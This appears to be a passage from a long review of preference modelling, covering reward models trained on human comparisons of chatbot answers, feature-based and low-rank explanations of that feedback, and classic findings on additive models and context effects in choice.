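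Payoffs also affect which rule people use. Bröder and Newell compared 11 experimental conditions in which facts cost the same but differed in how much they improved people's earnings. People used take-the-best more when it earned more relative to a weighted sum, with a correlation of 0.83. But in every condition, a substantial minority used the less profitable rule, and the researchers could not predict from 15 personality traits who would use which rule.

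Rieskamp and Otto proposed in 2006 that people learn from experience which rule to use. According to *The importance of learning when making inferences*, people use each rule in proportion to how well they expect it to work. Someone whose expectation is 30 for adding up and 10 for take-the-best will add up three times out of four. Each outcome then changes the expectation for the rule they used. The theory explains why some people buy too much information at first and gradually stop doing so.

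The theory fits best when all the problems are of the same type. *When to use which heuristic* proposes that people also learn which rule works well on which kind of problem, which would let them switch rules from one problem to the next.

To predict someone's choices in different conditions, a learner therefore has to learn several rules and what makes the person switch between them. By the same counting formula that gives 448 examples for one lexicographic order over 16 attributes, only about 970 are enough for two such orders and a checklist that determines which one applies. The checklist can have up to four conditions, chosen from 16 features of the situation. But the learner has to observe those features, and the examples have to come from the same mix of situations as the choices it will predict. If all 970 come from relaxed surveys with two options each, the person may use only one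 of the two orders in them.

Some causes of switching can't be observed in the current situation. Bröder and Newell describe experiments in which the payoffs changed partway through, making a previously profitable rule wasteful. Most people kept using the old rule, and a hint about the change or a switch to a similar task helped only slightly. Newcomers given the same choices tended to use the rule that was now profitable. A learner that recorded only the options and the choices would infer that the two groups had different preferences, when they differed only in what they had practised earlier in the session.

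## How few features explain human feedback on language models

Two chatbot answers may differ in length, tone, accuracy, layout and many other ways at once. They don't come with a list of attributes, as flats often do, so researchers who want to know how many attributes matter must first find them in the data. They have tried several methods, which count different things.

### From comparisons to a reward model

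A reward model learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, such as a question. It is usually a language model that the developer has altered to produce a score instead of text. Training adjusts it until the logit formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write the penalty for each comparison as

loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

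where r is the score. If the chosen answer is ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it is behind by 1, the loss is 1.31. Each training step raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's, by an amount proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong answer. That probability is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the model learns most from its mistakes.

A typical reward model turns the prompt and the answer into a few thousand numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. This last step is an additive model like the ones in conjoint studies, but its attributes have no names, so a developer can see which answer scores higher without learning why.

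### Thirty-two features

Researchers used to pick a feature and test whether people liked it. As an example, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, cite 2023 work by Sharma and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This approach can only find preferences that somebody thought to test, so Movva and colleagues used a program to look for features.

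The researchers converted each answer into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. To describe a feature in words, such as "uses emojis", they gave a language model pairs in which that feature was strong. Finally, they used the features to predict people's choices.

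The measure of success was AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that the model gives the first answer a better chance of winning in a comparison the first answer won than in one it lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The 32 features averaged 0.672 across five datasets, against 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same choices.

| Dataset | 32 features | All 1,536 numbers | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
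|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes on a public chatbot site) | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM (value-laden conversations, 75 countries) | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment (value-laden conversations, five countries) | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit (votes on people's comments) | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers) | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

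The shares average 67%. Using so few features accounts for only about a third of the gap between 0.672 and 0.766. The other two-thirds remained even when the researchers used all 1,536 numbers, so it comes from using a weighted sum of a fixed embedding instead of a trained reward model.

Using 64 or 128 features instead of 32 did not raise the average AUC. On Community Alignment, going from 32 to 128 increased the number of distinct features from 24 to 72. The answers in that dataset differ in dozens of ways that a reader could describe, but the additional features don't help predict choices. The effective dimensionality is therefore low compared with other models of this kind. With 32 features, choices are predicted nearly as well as with the reward model on LMArena, but much worse on HH-RLHF.

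Even the reward model may be a poor measure of human preferences. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF, and all of them had an AUC below 0.74. The best AUC rose to 0.84 when they gave each model four more signals: the answer's length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was, and how similar it was to the prompt. Each signal had only a weak effect alone, but their interactions influenced the predictions.

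Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. Correctness may decide those comparisons, and an embedding is unlikely to capture it. Their result therefore covers only matters of taste and judgment. Including the removed questions might add just one feature, "correct", but a learner would need to know a lot to recognise it.

### What a dataset can measure

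Movva and colleagues call the features on which a dataset's paired answers differ its measurable preferences, and the features that predict which answer people choose its expressed preferences. If the two answers in every pair are equally religious, researchers can't learn from the dataset whether people prefer religious or secular answers, however much they care. The survey of Sydney commuters had the same limitation, because it never offered them a home at a much higher price.

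PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed people to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, and those answers differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with a subject such as abortion. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with "diverse values", so its answers differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice. A researcher who used only one dataset would get a different list of what people care about depending on which one they chose.

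Expressed preferences can reverse between datasets. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant. Refusing a request lowers that chance by 31 percentage points on LMArena, while going along with a violent or illegal request lowers it by 14 points on HH-RLHF. A flippant joke helps an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurts it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone clearly helps on LMArena, but on PRISM it hurts more than any other feature compared. A few preferences, such as those for direct answers and structured formatting, hold across all the datasets.

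The datasets differ in their participants, prompts and answers, so these comparisons can't show which of the three causes the reversals. Developers often combine several datasets to train one model, and opposite effects, such as those of jokes, may then cancel out.

The largest effect among the examples from Community Alignment is also misleading. Answers that emphasise environmental sustainability are 34 points less likely to win, apparently because people disliked the change of subject. When someone asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, for example, the rejected answer said that sustainability should come first and suggested renting. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of the participants place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model that learned a general penalty for mentioning sustainability would predict these choices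 well, but would give low scores to good answers about cutting emissions.

Adding the prompt to the embeddings raised the average AUC across the datasets only from 0.717 to 0.722, although this example suggests that the prompt should matter a great deal. Movva and colleagues suggest that answers often reveal what the prompt was. For example, an answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" shows what the user asked for.

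Another likely reason is that both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so in an additive model the prompt gives neither much of an advantage. The prompt can matter only by changing how much some feature of the answer counts, which requires interactions. When the researchers added interactions between prompt and answer, the average rose only to 0.726, but the score on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674. The reward model, which processes the prompt and answer together, reached 0.789 on that dataset. The small average gain is therefore weak evidence that people judge answers in the same way whatever the prompt.

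### Reasons written by a language model

Human feedback seems even simpler in the work of Vodrahalli and colleagues, where 21 categories cover over 89% of the preferences that a language model, GPT-4o, inferred. The researchers gave GPT-4o 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, told it which answer had won, and asked for the most likely stylistic reasons. GPT-4o then grouped its reasons into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons.

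The 89% is the share of GPT-4o's labels that fall into those 21 categories. It doesn't measure how well the categories explain people's choices, though the paper's abstract makes it sound as if it does by calling it a share of "preference variation". A single category called "better answer", for example, would cover every label but wouldn't help predict which answer people choose.

The researchers also asked 50 people to explain 20 choices each. The raters saw a prompt, two responses and which one somebody else had preferred, then picked from five suggested reasons and "other". They picked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" 8.35% of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that the categories cover over 90% of real human preferences. But the raters were guessing at a stranger's motives from a list of suggestions, so their answers show only that the suggestions were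 plausible.

Movva and colleagues had a somewhat better check, because some participants in Community Alignment had explained their choices. A language model judged that the explanation matched at least one of the roughly four features active in that pair in 60.4% of 5,000 comparisons, and at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features in 33.3%.

### Directions in which answers differ

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, analyzed 550,000 comparisons, some judged by people and some by GPT models, without using verbal reasons for the judgments. For each comparison, they subtracted the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen answer's. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that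 accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction, called a component, can serve as a simple reward model that scores answers by how far they lie along that direction.

When the embeddings came from a small language model, the first component was right on 73.5% of a standard test of reward models, about the same as the 73.3% for a reward model trained in the usual way on the same embeddings. Other components did much better on particular qualities, which suggests that one dimension is not enough. The tenth was right on 96% of comparisons about humour, against 69% for the trained model. The 96% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers report the best of 100 components on each small test.

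They then treated each quality, such as humour or scientific rigour, as a new user, and used five comparisons to decide how much weight to give each of the 100 components. Average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 90.0%. Using more than 100 of the 2,048 components added little. But 100 random directions, weighted the same way, reached 84.8%, achieving 72% of the improvement. With a larger model, the best random directions achieved only about 36% of the improvement. Much of the small model's gain therefore came from having many directions to choose from, and less from finding the right ones.

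The components also depend very little on what people chose. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers only reverses the sign of a difference, and the sign disappears because the paper's PCA formula multiplies each difference by itself. If people had made the opposite choice in half the comparisons, the components would have been almost the same. The figure of 100 components is therefore mainly about measurable preferences. People's choices enter only afterwards, when the five comparisons set the weights.

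In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) assume that a few factors drive most everyday choices. They ask a language model for reasons to pick each option in a pair. The model then condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions and judges which options score higher on each. For each dimension, the researchers find the direction in the embeddings that best matches the model's judgments.

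| Options | Named dimensions | Share of the variation between options captured | Share of what the same number of PCA components would capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15.1% | 57.8% |
| Films | 10 | 14.6% | 46.8% |
| Wines | 15 | 17.2% | 53.0% |
| Chatbot answers | 15 | 6.2% | 14.4% |

These percentages, too, describe how the options differ, so a low figure could mean that most differences are irrelevant to people. To test this, the researchers had about 450 people make 20 choices each between responses to dilemmas, and another 449 choose between films. Models limited to the named dimensions predicted choices 8.1 percentage points better for dilemmas and 6.8 points better for films than models using the same number of random directions. They also did at least as well as models that used PCA components, which capture about twice as much variation. For these two kinds of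 choice, ten named dimensions seem to contain much of what a learner can pick up from 20 answers. The researchers did not run the same test on chatbot answers, where the named dimensions capture the least variation and overlap the most.

In one version of the film study, participants confirmed or removed each of the model's guesses about their tastes. This did not improve predictions, but people clearly preferred the resulting description of themselves. That is another reason to be cautious about the raters' approval of GPT-4o's explanations.

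### How much people differ from one another

So far, most of these methods give everyone the same weights. A low-rank reward model lets people differ, but only in a few respects. It has K scoring functions that everyone shares, and each person has their own weights:

r(person, answer) = w₁R₁(answer) + … + w_K R_K(answer)

A reward model can combine K functions shared by all users, weighting them differently for each user. One function might reward detail, for example, and another might reward brevity. Once the model has learned the functions from many people, it has to learn only K weights for a new user, whereas a separate reward model for that user might need 4,096. Bose and colleagues use this approach, as does *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025).

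*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method that models each person as a mixture of a few prototypes. With two prototypes, it predicted 92.8% of choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and 91.6% for new users after ten comparisons each. Two was the right number because this version of the data was constructed with two groups, one that always preferred longer summaries and one that always preferred shorter ones. On real choices between computer-generated images, a single prototype was enough to beat earlier models. Chen and colleagues point out that data collectors often give annotators strict rules for judging, which makes their answers more alike.

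In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) looked for personal differences in two datasets designed to include them, Community Alignment and PRISM. They split each person's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part. For 200 participants in Community Alignment, who had made a median of 225 comparisons each, the full model was correct about 67% of the time, three percentage points better than the reward model it started from. Removing all the personal parts changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, whether the model had one shared function or 20. Personal weights didn't help on PRISM either, though it has far less data per person.

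The method can find personal differences when they are large. In an invented population with conflicting tastes, a direction shared by all users was right 52% of the time, while each user's own direction was right 91% of the time. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They caution that real differences could be weaker or take another form.

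Eldagla and colleagues' results also cast doubt on an earlier report by Bose and colleagues that personal weights improved predictions. Bose and colleagues told them that a bug in the data preparation had affected the published figures. In the corrected comparison, the older method was right on 99.5% of its training examples but only 61% of new ones, so it had mostly memorised people's answers.

For new users, personal weights learned from five comparisons predicted 1.2 points worse than the shared weights alone. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) attributes such unreliability to methods that estimate each person's weights separately and ignore the uncertainty in those estimates. Conjoint studies use hierarchical Bayes to address the same problem.

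Movva and colleagues found that most participants in Community Alignment prefer lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% prefer paragraphs. Giving each person their own weight for this feature alone, learned from 16 of their conversations, improved AUC by about one percentage point. That gain is small, even though people differed more on this feature than on any other. Eldagla and colleagues may have missed this difference because their model had to find the relevant direction by itself.

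If one shared direction predicts preferences as well as 20 directions weighted separately for each person, the model has captured little disagreement between people that improves its predictions. The shared preference may still be complex, because a single direction can represent a complex concept, such as "elephant".

### Annotator agreement as a limit

Annotators who see the same two answers often choose differently, which limits the accuracy of any model that gives everyone the same scores. If two annotators agree on 75% of pairs, the calculation used for repeated answers gives a limit between 75% and 85%. Personal weights can raise the limit if the people who disagree with the majority consistently want something different, but not if they would have chosen the other answer on another day.

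Movva and colleagues' reward model predicted 68.6% of held-out choices in Community Alignment, and a model nearly three times as large predicted 68.7%. Both may be close to the noise ceiling, or both may miss the same patterns. In the small test that repeated comparisons after three days, the ceiling for a personal model was between 68% and 80%. If the ceiling is similar for Community Alignment, the reward model could be at the ceiling or about 11 points below it.

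This uncertainty also affects estimates of how many features explain the feedback. On Community Alignment, 32 features achieve 70% of the reward model's gain over guessing. If the accuracy ceiling is 80%, the reward model achieves 62% of the possible gain, so the features achieve roughly 43% of it. Developers could reduce the uncertainty by showing annotators some of the same pairs twice.

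## Why simple models fit even when the real rule is not simple

A weighted sum of a few attributes often predicts people's choices well, but this doesn't show that people choose by weighing those attributes. Very different rules can lead to the same choices, and on the options researchers usually test, even a model that badly misdescribes how people choose can predict most of their choices.

### Different rules, same choices

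An additive model with steeply falling weights, such as 8, 4, 2 and 1 for four yes-or-no attributes, predicts exactly the same choices as a lexicographic order. A renter who follows such an order never adds anything up, but their choices between flats could not show this. A researcher would need another kind of evidence, such as which facts the renter looks up.

Additive models can also reproduce many screening rules. If a flat earns one point for each of four tests it passes, a cutoff of four points gives a conjunctive rule and a cutoff of one point gives a disjunctive rule.

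No weighted sum with a cutoff can exactly match a renter who has two checklists and accepts flats that are either cheap and large or quiet and near work. The weights in each of those pairs must add up to at least the cutoff, so all four weights must total at least twice the cutoff. But the renter rejects flats that are only cheap and quiet, or only large and near work. The weights in each of these pairs must add up to less than the cutoff, so the same four weights must total less than twice the cutoff.

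The best weighted sum still comes close. It gives two points each for cheap and large, one point each for quiet and near work, and accepts any flat with at least four points. It is right for 15 of the 16 combinations, and its only mistake is to reject flats that are quiet and near work but neither cheap nor large. If all combinations are equally common, it is 94% accurate, and the error would be hard to notice among the renter's own inconsistencies.

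A model can predict well without recovering the true rule, even when that rule is additive. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, 2024) discusses rules like that of a car buyer who might accept any car with enough of the features on a private list. A computer can efficiently find decimal weights that predict the buyer's decisions as accurately as required. Finding the list itself is NP-hard, so it can be impractical when there are many features. Finding the lexicographic order that best fits inconsistent answers is also NP-hard.

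### Why crude weights predict well

The exact weights in a linear model often matter little. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a test that Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published in 1974. For several prediction problems, they put the variables on a common scale and set each one to count in the right direction. They then drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each problem. The table gives the average correlations between the predictions and the actual outcomes.

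| Outcome to predict | Human judges | Additive model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| First-year grades of psychology students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of psychology students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Researchers fitted the model in the second column of figures to the judges' own predictions, and it predicted better than the judges did. Dawes explained this in 1971 by saying that the model captured the judges' valid principles and left out their fatigue and boredom. But models with random weights predicted about as well or better. Dawes (1972) withdrew the explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, writing "I was wrong." The model's accuracy did not show that it contained anything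 specific to the judges beyond the direction in which each variable counted.

These problems have a flat maximum, meaning that weights near the best ones predict almost as well. Suppose one renter cares twice as much about low rent as about a short commute, and another cares twice as much about the commute. If the two attributes are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the renters' scores for the same apartments have a correlation of 0.80. If cheap apartments also tend to be close to work, with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the renters' scores rises to 0.93, and a researcher could easily mistake one renter for the other.

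Dawes notes that this robustness depends on the attributes not being negatively correlated. In many cities, low rent and a short commute are negatively correlated, because cheap flats tend to be far from the centre. If that correlation is −0.5, the two renters' scores have a correlation of only 0.50. Weights that seemed good enough in a survey with independent attributes may therefore do badly in a real market, where renters have to give up one advantage to get another.

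Measurement error also makes rules look more additive than they are. Suppose a renter accepts a flat only if it passes strict cutoffs for light and quiet, but a researcher can measure both only roughly. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, a flat that measures exactly at both cutoffs passes both about 25% of the time. A flat that measures exactly at the quiet cutoff but far above the light cutoff passes both about 50% of the time. Extra light seems to make up for uncertain quiet, although the renter never trades one for the other. Dawes shows that as the error grows, the boundary between accepted and rejected options approaches a straight line, which is what an additive model assumes.

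### Interactions that reverse an attribute's effect

Weighted sums work well when more of each attribute is better whatever the levels of the others, a condition that Dawes calls conditionally monotone. Under this condition, they can fit well even when attributes interact strongly. In one experiment, people learned to value ellipses by size, eccentricity and greyness. The true value was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are the scores on the three attributes, so each attribute mattered only in combination with another. The sum of the three scores still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. For example, scores of 1, 2 and 3 give a true value of 11, and three scores of 2 give 12, while both sets add up to 6.

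An additive model fails if an attribute's effect changes direction. Suppose a renter likes a balcony on a quiet street and dislikes one just as strongly on a busy street, and half the flats are on each kind of street. The balcony's average effect is zero, so an additive model gives it no weight and cannot predict any choice that depends on it.

Even then, the overall fit can look good if other attributes matter more. In *The Devil Rides Again*, Birnbaum (1973) invented ratings of neuroticism that depend on two test scores. A higher second score raises the rating when the first score is low and lowers it when the first score is high. The ratings follow a multiplicative rule perfectly. Yet an additive model had a correlation of 0.930 with them, compared with only 0.899 for the usual multiplicative model, because researchers normally fit the multiplicative model as if they knew each scale's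 true zero point. At the highest first score, each extra point on the second test lowers the rating by 2, but the additive model predicts a rise of 1.5. A model can therefore fit better overall and still be wrong about the effect of a change, which is also the risk with the opposite forecasts for Garmin and Magellan.

Birnbaum recommends plotting the ratings against one attribute, with a separate line for each level of the other. If the attributes' effects add up, the lines are parallel. Real data often fail this test. In Birnbaum (1974), *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions*, people rated how likeable someone would be from two adjectives, and each adjective had more effect when the other was more favourable. But stretching parts of the rating scale could make the lines parallel, so people may have combined the adjectives additively and used the scale unevenly. Stretching the scale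 cannot change which of two ratings is higher, so reversals in that order are much better evidence against an additive rule.

### Attributes that occur together

A model can also leave out half of someone's rule and still predict well if two attributes usually occur together. Suppose a renter accepts only flats with both double glazing (A) and good heating (B). Half of all flats have A and half have B. Landlords usually install both in the same renovation, so 95% of flats have both or neither. Suppose a model learns the rule "accept if A".

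| The flat has | Share of flats now | Share if A and B were independent | Renter's decision | Learner's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 47.5% | 25% | Accept | Accept |
| A only | 2.5% | 25% | Reject | Accept |
| B only | 2.5% | 25% | Reject | Reject |
| Neither | 47.5% | 25% | Reject | Reject |

The learner is right about 97.5% of flats, and its 2.5% error is within the 10% that the earlier learning guarantees allow. If landlords start to install double glazing and good heating separately, so that A and B become independent, its accuracy falls to 75%. It is wrong about every flat with double glazing but poor heating, as it was when such flats were rare.

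More data would eventually expose the mistake, but that could take many examples. In 50 randomly chosen flats, there is a 28% chance that every flat with A also has B. Both rules then fit every answer, and a learner that favours short rules will pick the wrong one. Inconsistent answers make the difference harder to detect. If the renter departs from their own rule 20% of the time at random, the correct rule predicts 80% of decisions and "accept if A" predicts 78.5%.

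Conjoint designs avoid this problem for the attributes they list, but records of real purchases and comparisons of chatbot answers offer no such protection.

### Whether large tables are simple anyway

Some apparent simplicity may come from mathematics and have little to do with people. Suppose a table of film ratings has a row for each person and a column for each film. We can try to reproduce each rating by giving every person and every film r numbers, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The table's rank is the smallest r that reproduces every rating. Low-rank reward models assume that a small r is enough. When it is, researchers often conclude that only a few qualities of films, such as genre, matter.

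Udell and Townsend (2017), in *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?*, warn against this conclusion. They assume that every person and every film has a possibly very long list of hidden traits, and that each rating is a smooth function of the two lists. They rewrite this function as a sum of products, which may have an enormous number of terms. Then they apply the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that n points in a space with any number of dimensions can be mapped into about 8 ln(n)/ε² dimensions while changing the squared distances between them by at most a fraction ε. The rank needed to approximate every rating within a fixed error therefore grows only with the logarithm of the table's size.

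Udell and Townsend also state that this holds however many traits there are. Budzinskiy (2024), in *When big data actually are low-rank*, shows that this claim is not true in general, because their formula contains constants that grow extremely fast with the number of traits. The claim is true in some narrower cases, such as when a rating depends smoothly on the distance between a point representing the person and a point representing the film.

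The guaranteed ranks are also large. In the simplest case, with ratings between −1 and 1 and an error of up to 0.1, Budzinskiy calculates a rank of 21,713 for a table with 100,000 rows and columns, and 30,002 for one with ten million. The true rank may be lower, but a guarantee this large can't explain the small numbers in studies of human feedback, such as the 32 features that predict votes on LMArena nearly as well as a reward model does. The theorem is still a good reason not to read much into slow growth in the rank of a huge table.

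A model can also have a small error in every rating and still get people's rankings badly wrong. Udell and Townsend ran a simulation with 1,000 traits in which nearly every entry is within 0.03 of 0.135. Their loosest error limit was 0.03, so a table with 0.135 in every cell would almost meet it, even though that table contains no information about who prefers what.

Exact rankings are much harder to compress. Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre (2023), in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model*, study models that represent each person and each option as a point, with people preferring the options nearest to them. Suppose three people rank three films as follows:

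- Ana prefers a to b and b to c.
- Ben prefers b to c and c to a.
- Cara prefers c to a and a to b.

No arrangement on a line can reproduce these rankings, because each film is somebody's last choice and the film in the middle can't be the farthest from anyone. The same pattern with k people and k films requires at least k − 1 dimensions.

If people's rankings are random, and there are many more people and options than dimensions, almost every set of rankings contains a pattern the model can't fit. Thorburn and colleagues also considered adding one more random ranking to a model that already represents a great many. In some cases, even the closest ranking the model allows would put at least 7% of pairs in the wrong order on average.

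Real rankings are not random, as Thorburn and colleagues acknowledge. Nearly all renters prefer lower rent, for example, and such agreement reduces the number of dimensions needed. So when real rankings fit closely into a few dimensions, that is evidence that people's tastes have something in common, at least for the options they ranked.

### Separating wants from mistakes

Suppose a learner could predict every choice a renter will ever make. It still wouldn't know which of those choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Many combinations produce identical behaviour, including some absurd ones:

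- The renter wants exactly what they do, and never makes a mistake.
- The renter wants nothing, and simply behaves this way.
- The renter wants the opposite of what they do, and gets every decision wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that it does not help to choose the simplest explanation, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, and the absurd ones need only a few more lines of code. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines, so a sensible account of the renter is about as simple as one in which all their wants are reversed.

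Armstrong and Mindermann go on to conjecture that a sensible account is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this bias and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible account is a single character long.

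All these explanations predict the same choices, so the problem does not affect prediction. It matters when a machine is supposed to do better than the person would, for instance by finding the flat they would have chosen with more time and fewer biases. Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", which a learner can't derive from behaviour alone, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when somebody else is being irrational, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

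Ordinary choice models also make an assumption about how people choose. The logit formula assumes that people choose the better option more often, which rules out a renter who wants the opposite of what they choose. Limiting the reward to a weighted sum of a few attributes also helps, because a reward for "whatever the renter does" will rarely take that form. But this limit would not be enough on its own, because reversing the sign of every weight gives an equally simple sum.

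The logit assumption makes the model treat systematic mistakes as preferences. If a renter regularly overpays after viewing an expensive flat first, the model will underestimate how much they care about rent. Asking the renter which choices were mistakes may not solve this, because the answers may not be stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side.

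## How preferences change with the menu, the wording and the occasion

A renter may pay more for a flat after viewing an expensive one. A model that uses only each flat's own attributes can't predict this context effect. If such effects are large and common, a learner needs a richer model and more data to fit it.

### When another option changes the choice

The logit formula implies a strict rule about menus. If a renter is twice as likely to take flat a as flat b, that ratio must stay at two to one whatever other flats are available. Economists call this rule the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, write it as

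P(x | A) / P(y | A) = P(x | B) / P(y | B)

where P(x | A) is the probability of choosing x from menu A, and menus A and B both contain x and y.

Three well-known effects break the rule. In the attraction effect, adding an option plainly worse than an existing one makes the existing one more popular. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when a new one puts it in the middle of the range. In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its customers from the option it resembles. The figures for pens and cameras below come from *Choice in Context* (Simonson and Tversky, 1992), and those for flats are invented.

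| Effect | Shares with two options | Shares with a third option | Ratio that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | Good pen 36%, $6 in cash 64% | Good pen 46%, cash 52%, poor pen 2% | Good pen to cash: 0.56, then 0.88 |
| Compromise | $170 camera 50%, $240 camera 50% | $170 camera 22%, $240 camera 57%, $470 camera 21% | $240 camera to $170 camera: 1.0, then 2.6 |
| Similarity | Central flat 50%, suburban flat 50% | Central flat 25%, identical flat next door 25%, suburban flat 50% | Central flat to suburban flat: 1.0, then 0.5 |

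The similarity effect can occur without anyone changing their mind. If half of renters always prefer the centre and half always prefer the suburbs, adding a second central flat splits the first group between two flats and doesn't change what the second group chooses. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, note that a mixture of groups can break the rule in pooled data even if no individual is sensitive to context. The attraction effect is harder to explain this way. If everyone ranked the options in a fixed order, adding the poor pen could only have taken customers from the good one, but the good pen's share rose by ten points.

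Huber, Payne and Puto first reported the attraction effect in 1982, using products such as beer and cars, each described by two numbers. The effect may depend on that format. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) found that it usually disappeared when people tasted a drink, or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of a quality score. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reports many attempts to produce it with realistic products, few of which succeeded. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect requires people to notice that one option is worse than another and to have no strong preference beforehand. Someone viewing three flats may well not notice that one is worse than another in every respect. Someone comparing chatbot answers sees no quality scores either, so the effect may be rare there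 too.

Wording can change a choice even when the menu stays the same. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the descriptions gave the number of lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain over a gamble with the same average result. When the descriptions gave the number of deaths, only 22% chose the certain programme, under which 400 people would die. The outcomes were identical, so a model based only on outcomes must predict the same share for both descriptions.

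### Building the menu into a model

Seshadri and colleagues cite another finding by Tversky and Kahneman, that people are more willing to drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a cheap item than on an expensive one. In 1993, Tversky and Simonson proposed a model in which context changes the weight people put on each attribute, such as money or time. But they chose the form of those changes by hand and gave no method for learning the changes from choices.

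Seshadri and colleagues learn menu effects with a model that has a number for every ordered pair of options. Each number measures how much the presence of one option raises or lowers the appeal of the other, and an option's utility is the sum of these numbers over everything else on the menu. With n options, a logit model needs n − 1 numbers, theirs needs n(n − 1) − 1, and a model that allows every possible menu effect needs (n − 2)2^(n−1) + 1. For 20 options, the logit model needs 19 numbers, theirs needs 379, and the model that allows every menu effect needs more than nine million.

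In surveys of how people in the San Francisco area travelled to work (5,029 choices) and to the shops (3,157 choices), context mattered. The model predicted held-out trips better than a logit model, and better than a mixture of logit models for different groups of people. Limiting the model's complexity by compressing its pairwise numbers into a few dimensions improved its predictions further.

Reward models usually learn only from comparisons between two options, but a learner can't recover these 379 numbers that way, however many comparisons it collects. Twenty options make 190 pairs, so even perfect data would give only 190 probabilities. Seshadri and colleagues prove that menus of any single size have the same problem, and that choices from every pair and every triple are enough to recover the numbers.

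Tomlinson and Benson's model describes options by their attributes, so it can also make predictions about new options. Each attribute's weight rises or falls with the average level of every attribute on the menu. For example, a renter might care more about the commute when the flats on offer are expensive. This increases the number of weights for d attributes from d to d² + d, so five attributes need 30 weights and 21 attributes need 462.

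The table shows how well the model predicted held-out choices. The score is 0 if the model ranks the chosen option first and 1 if it ranks that option last, so lower is better.

| Choices | Attributes | Logit | Logit with context | Mixture of groups | Mixture with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels on Expedia | 5 | 0.386 | 0.380 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Alternative-fuel cars, menus of six | 21 | 0.294 | 0.266 | 0.293 | 0.280 |
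| Sushi, menus of ten | 6 | 0.273 | 0.274 | 0.272 | 0.273 |
| Cars, in pairs | 4 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.357 |

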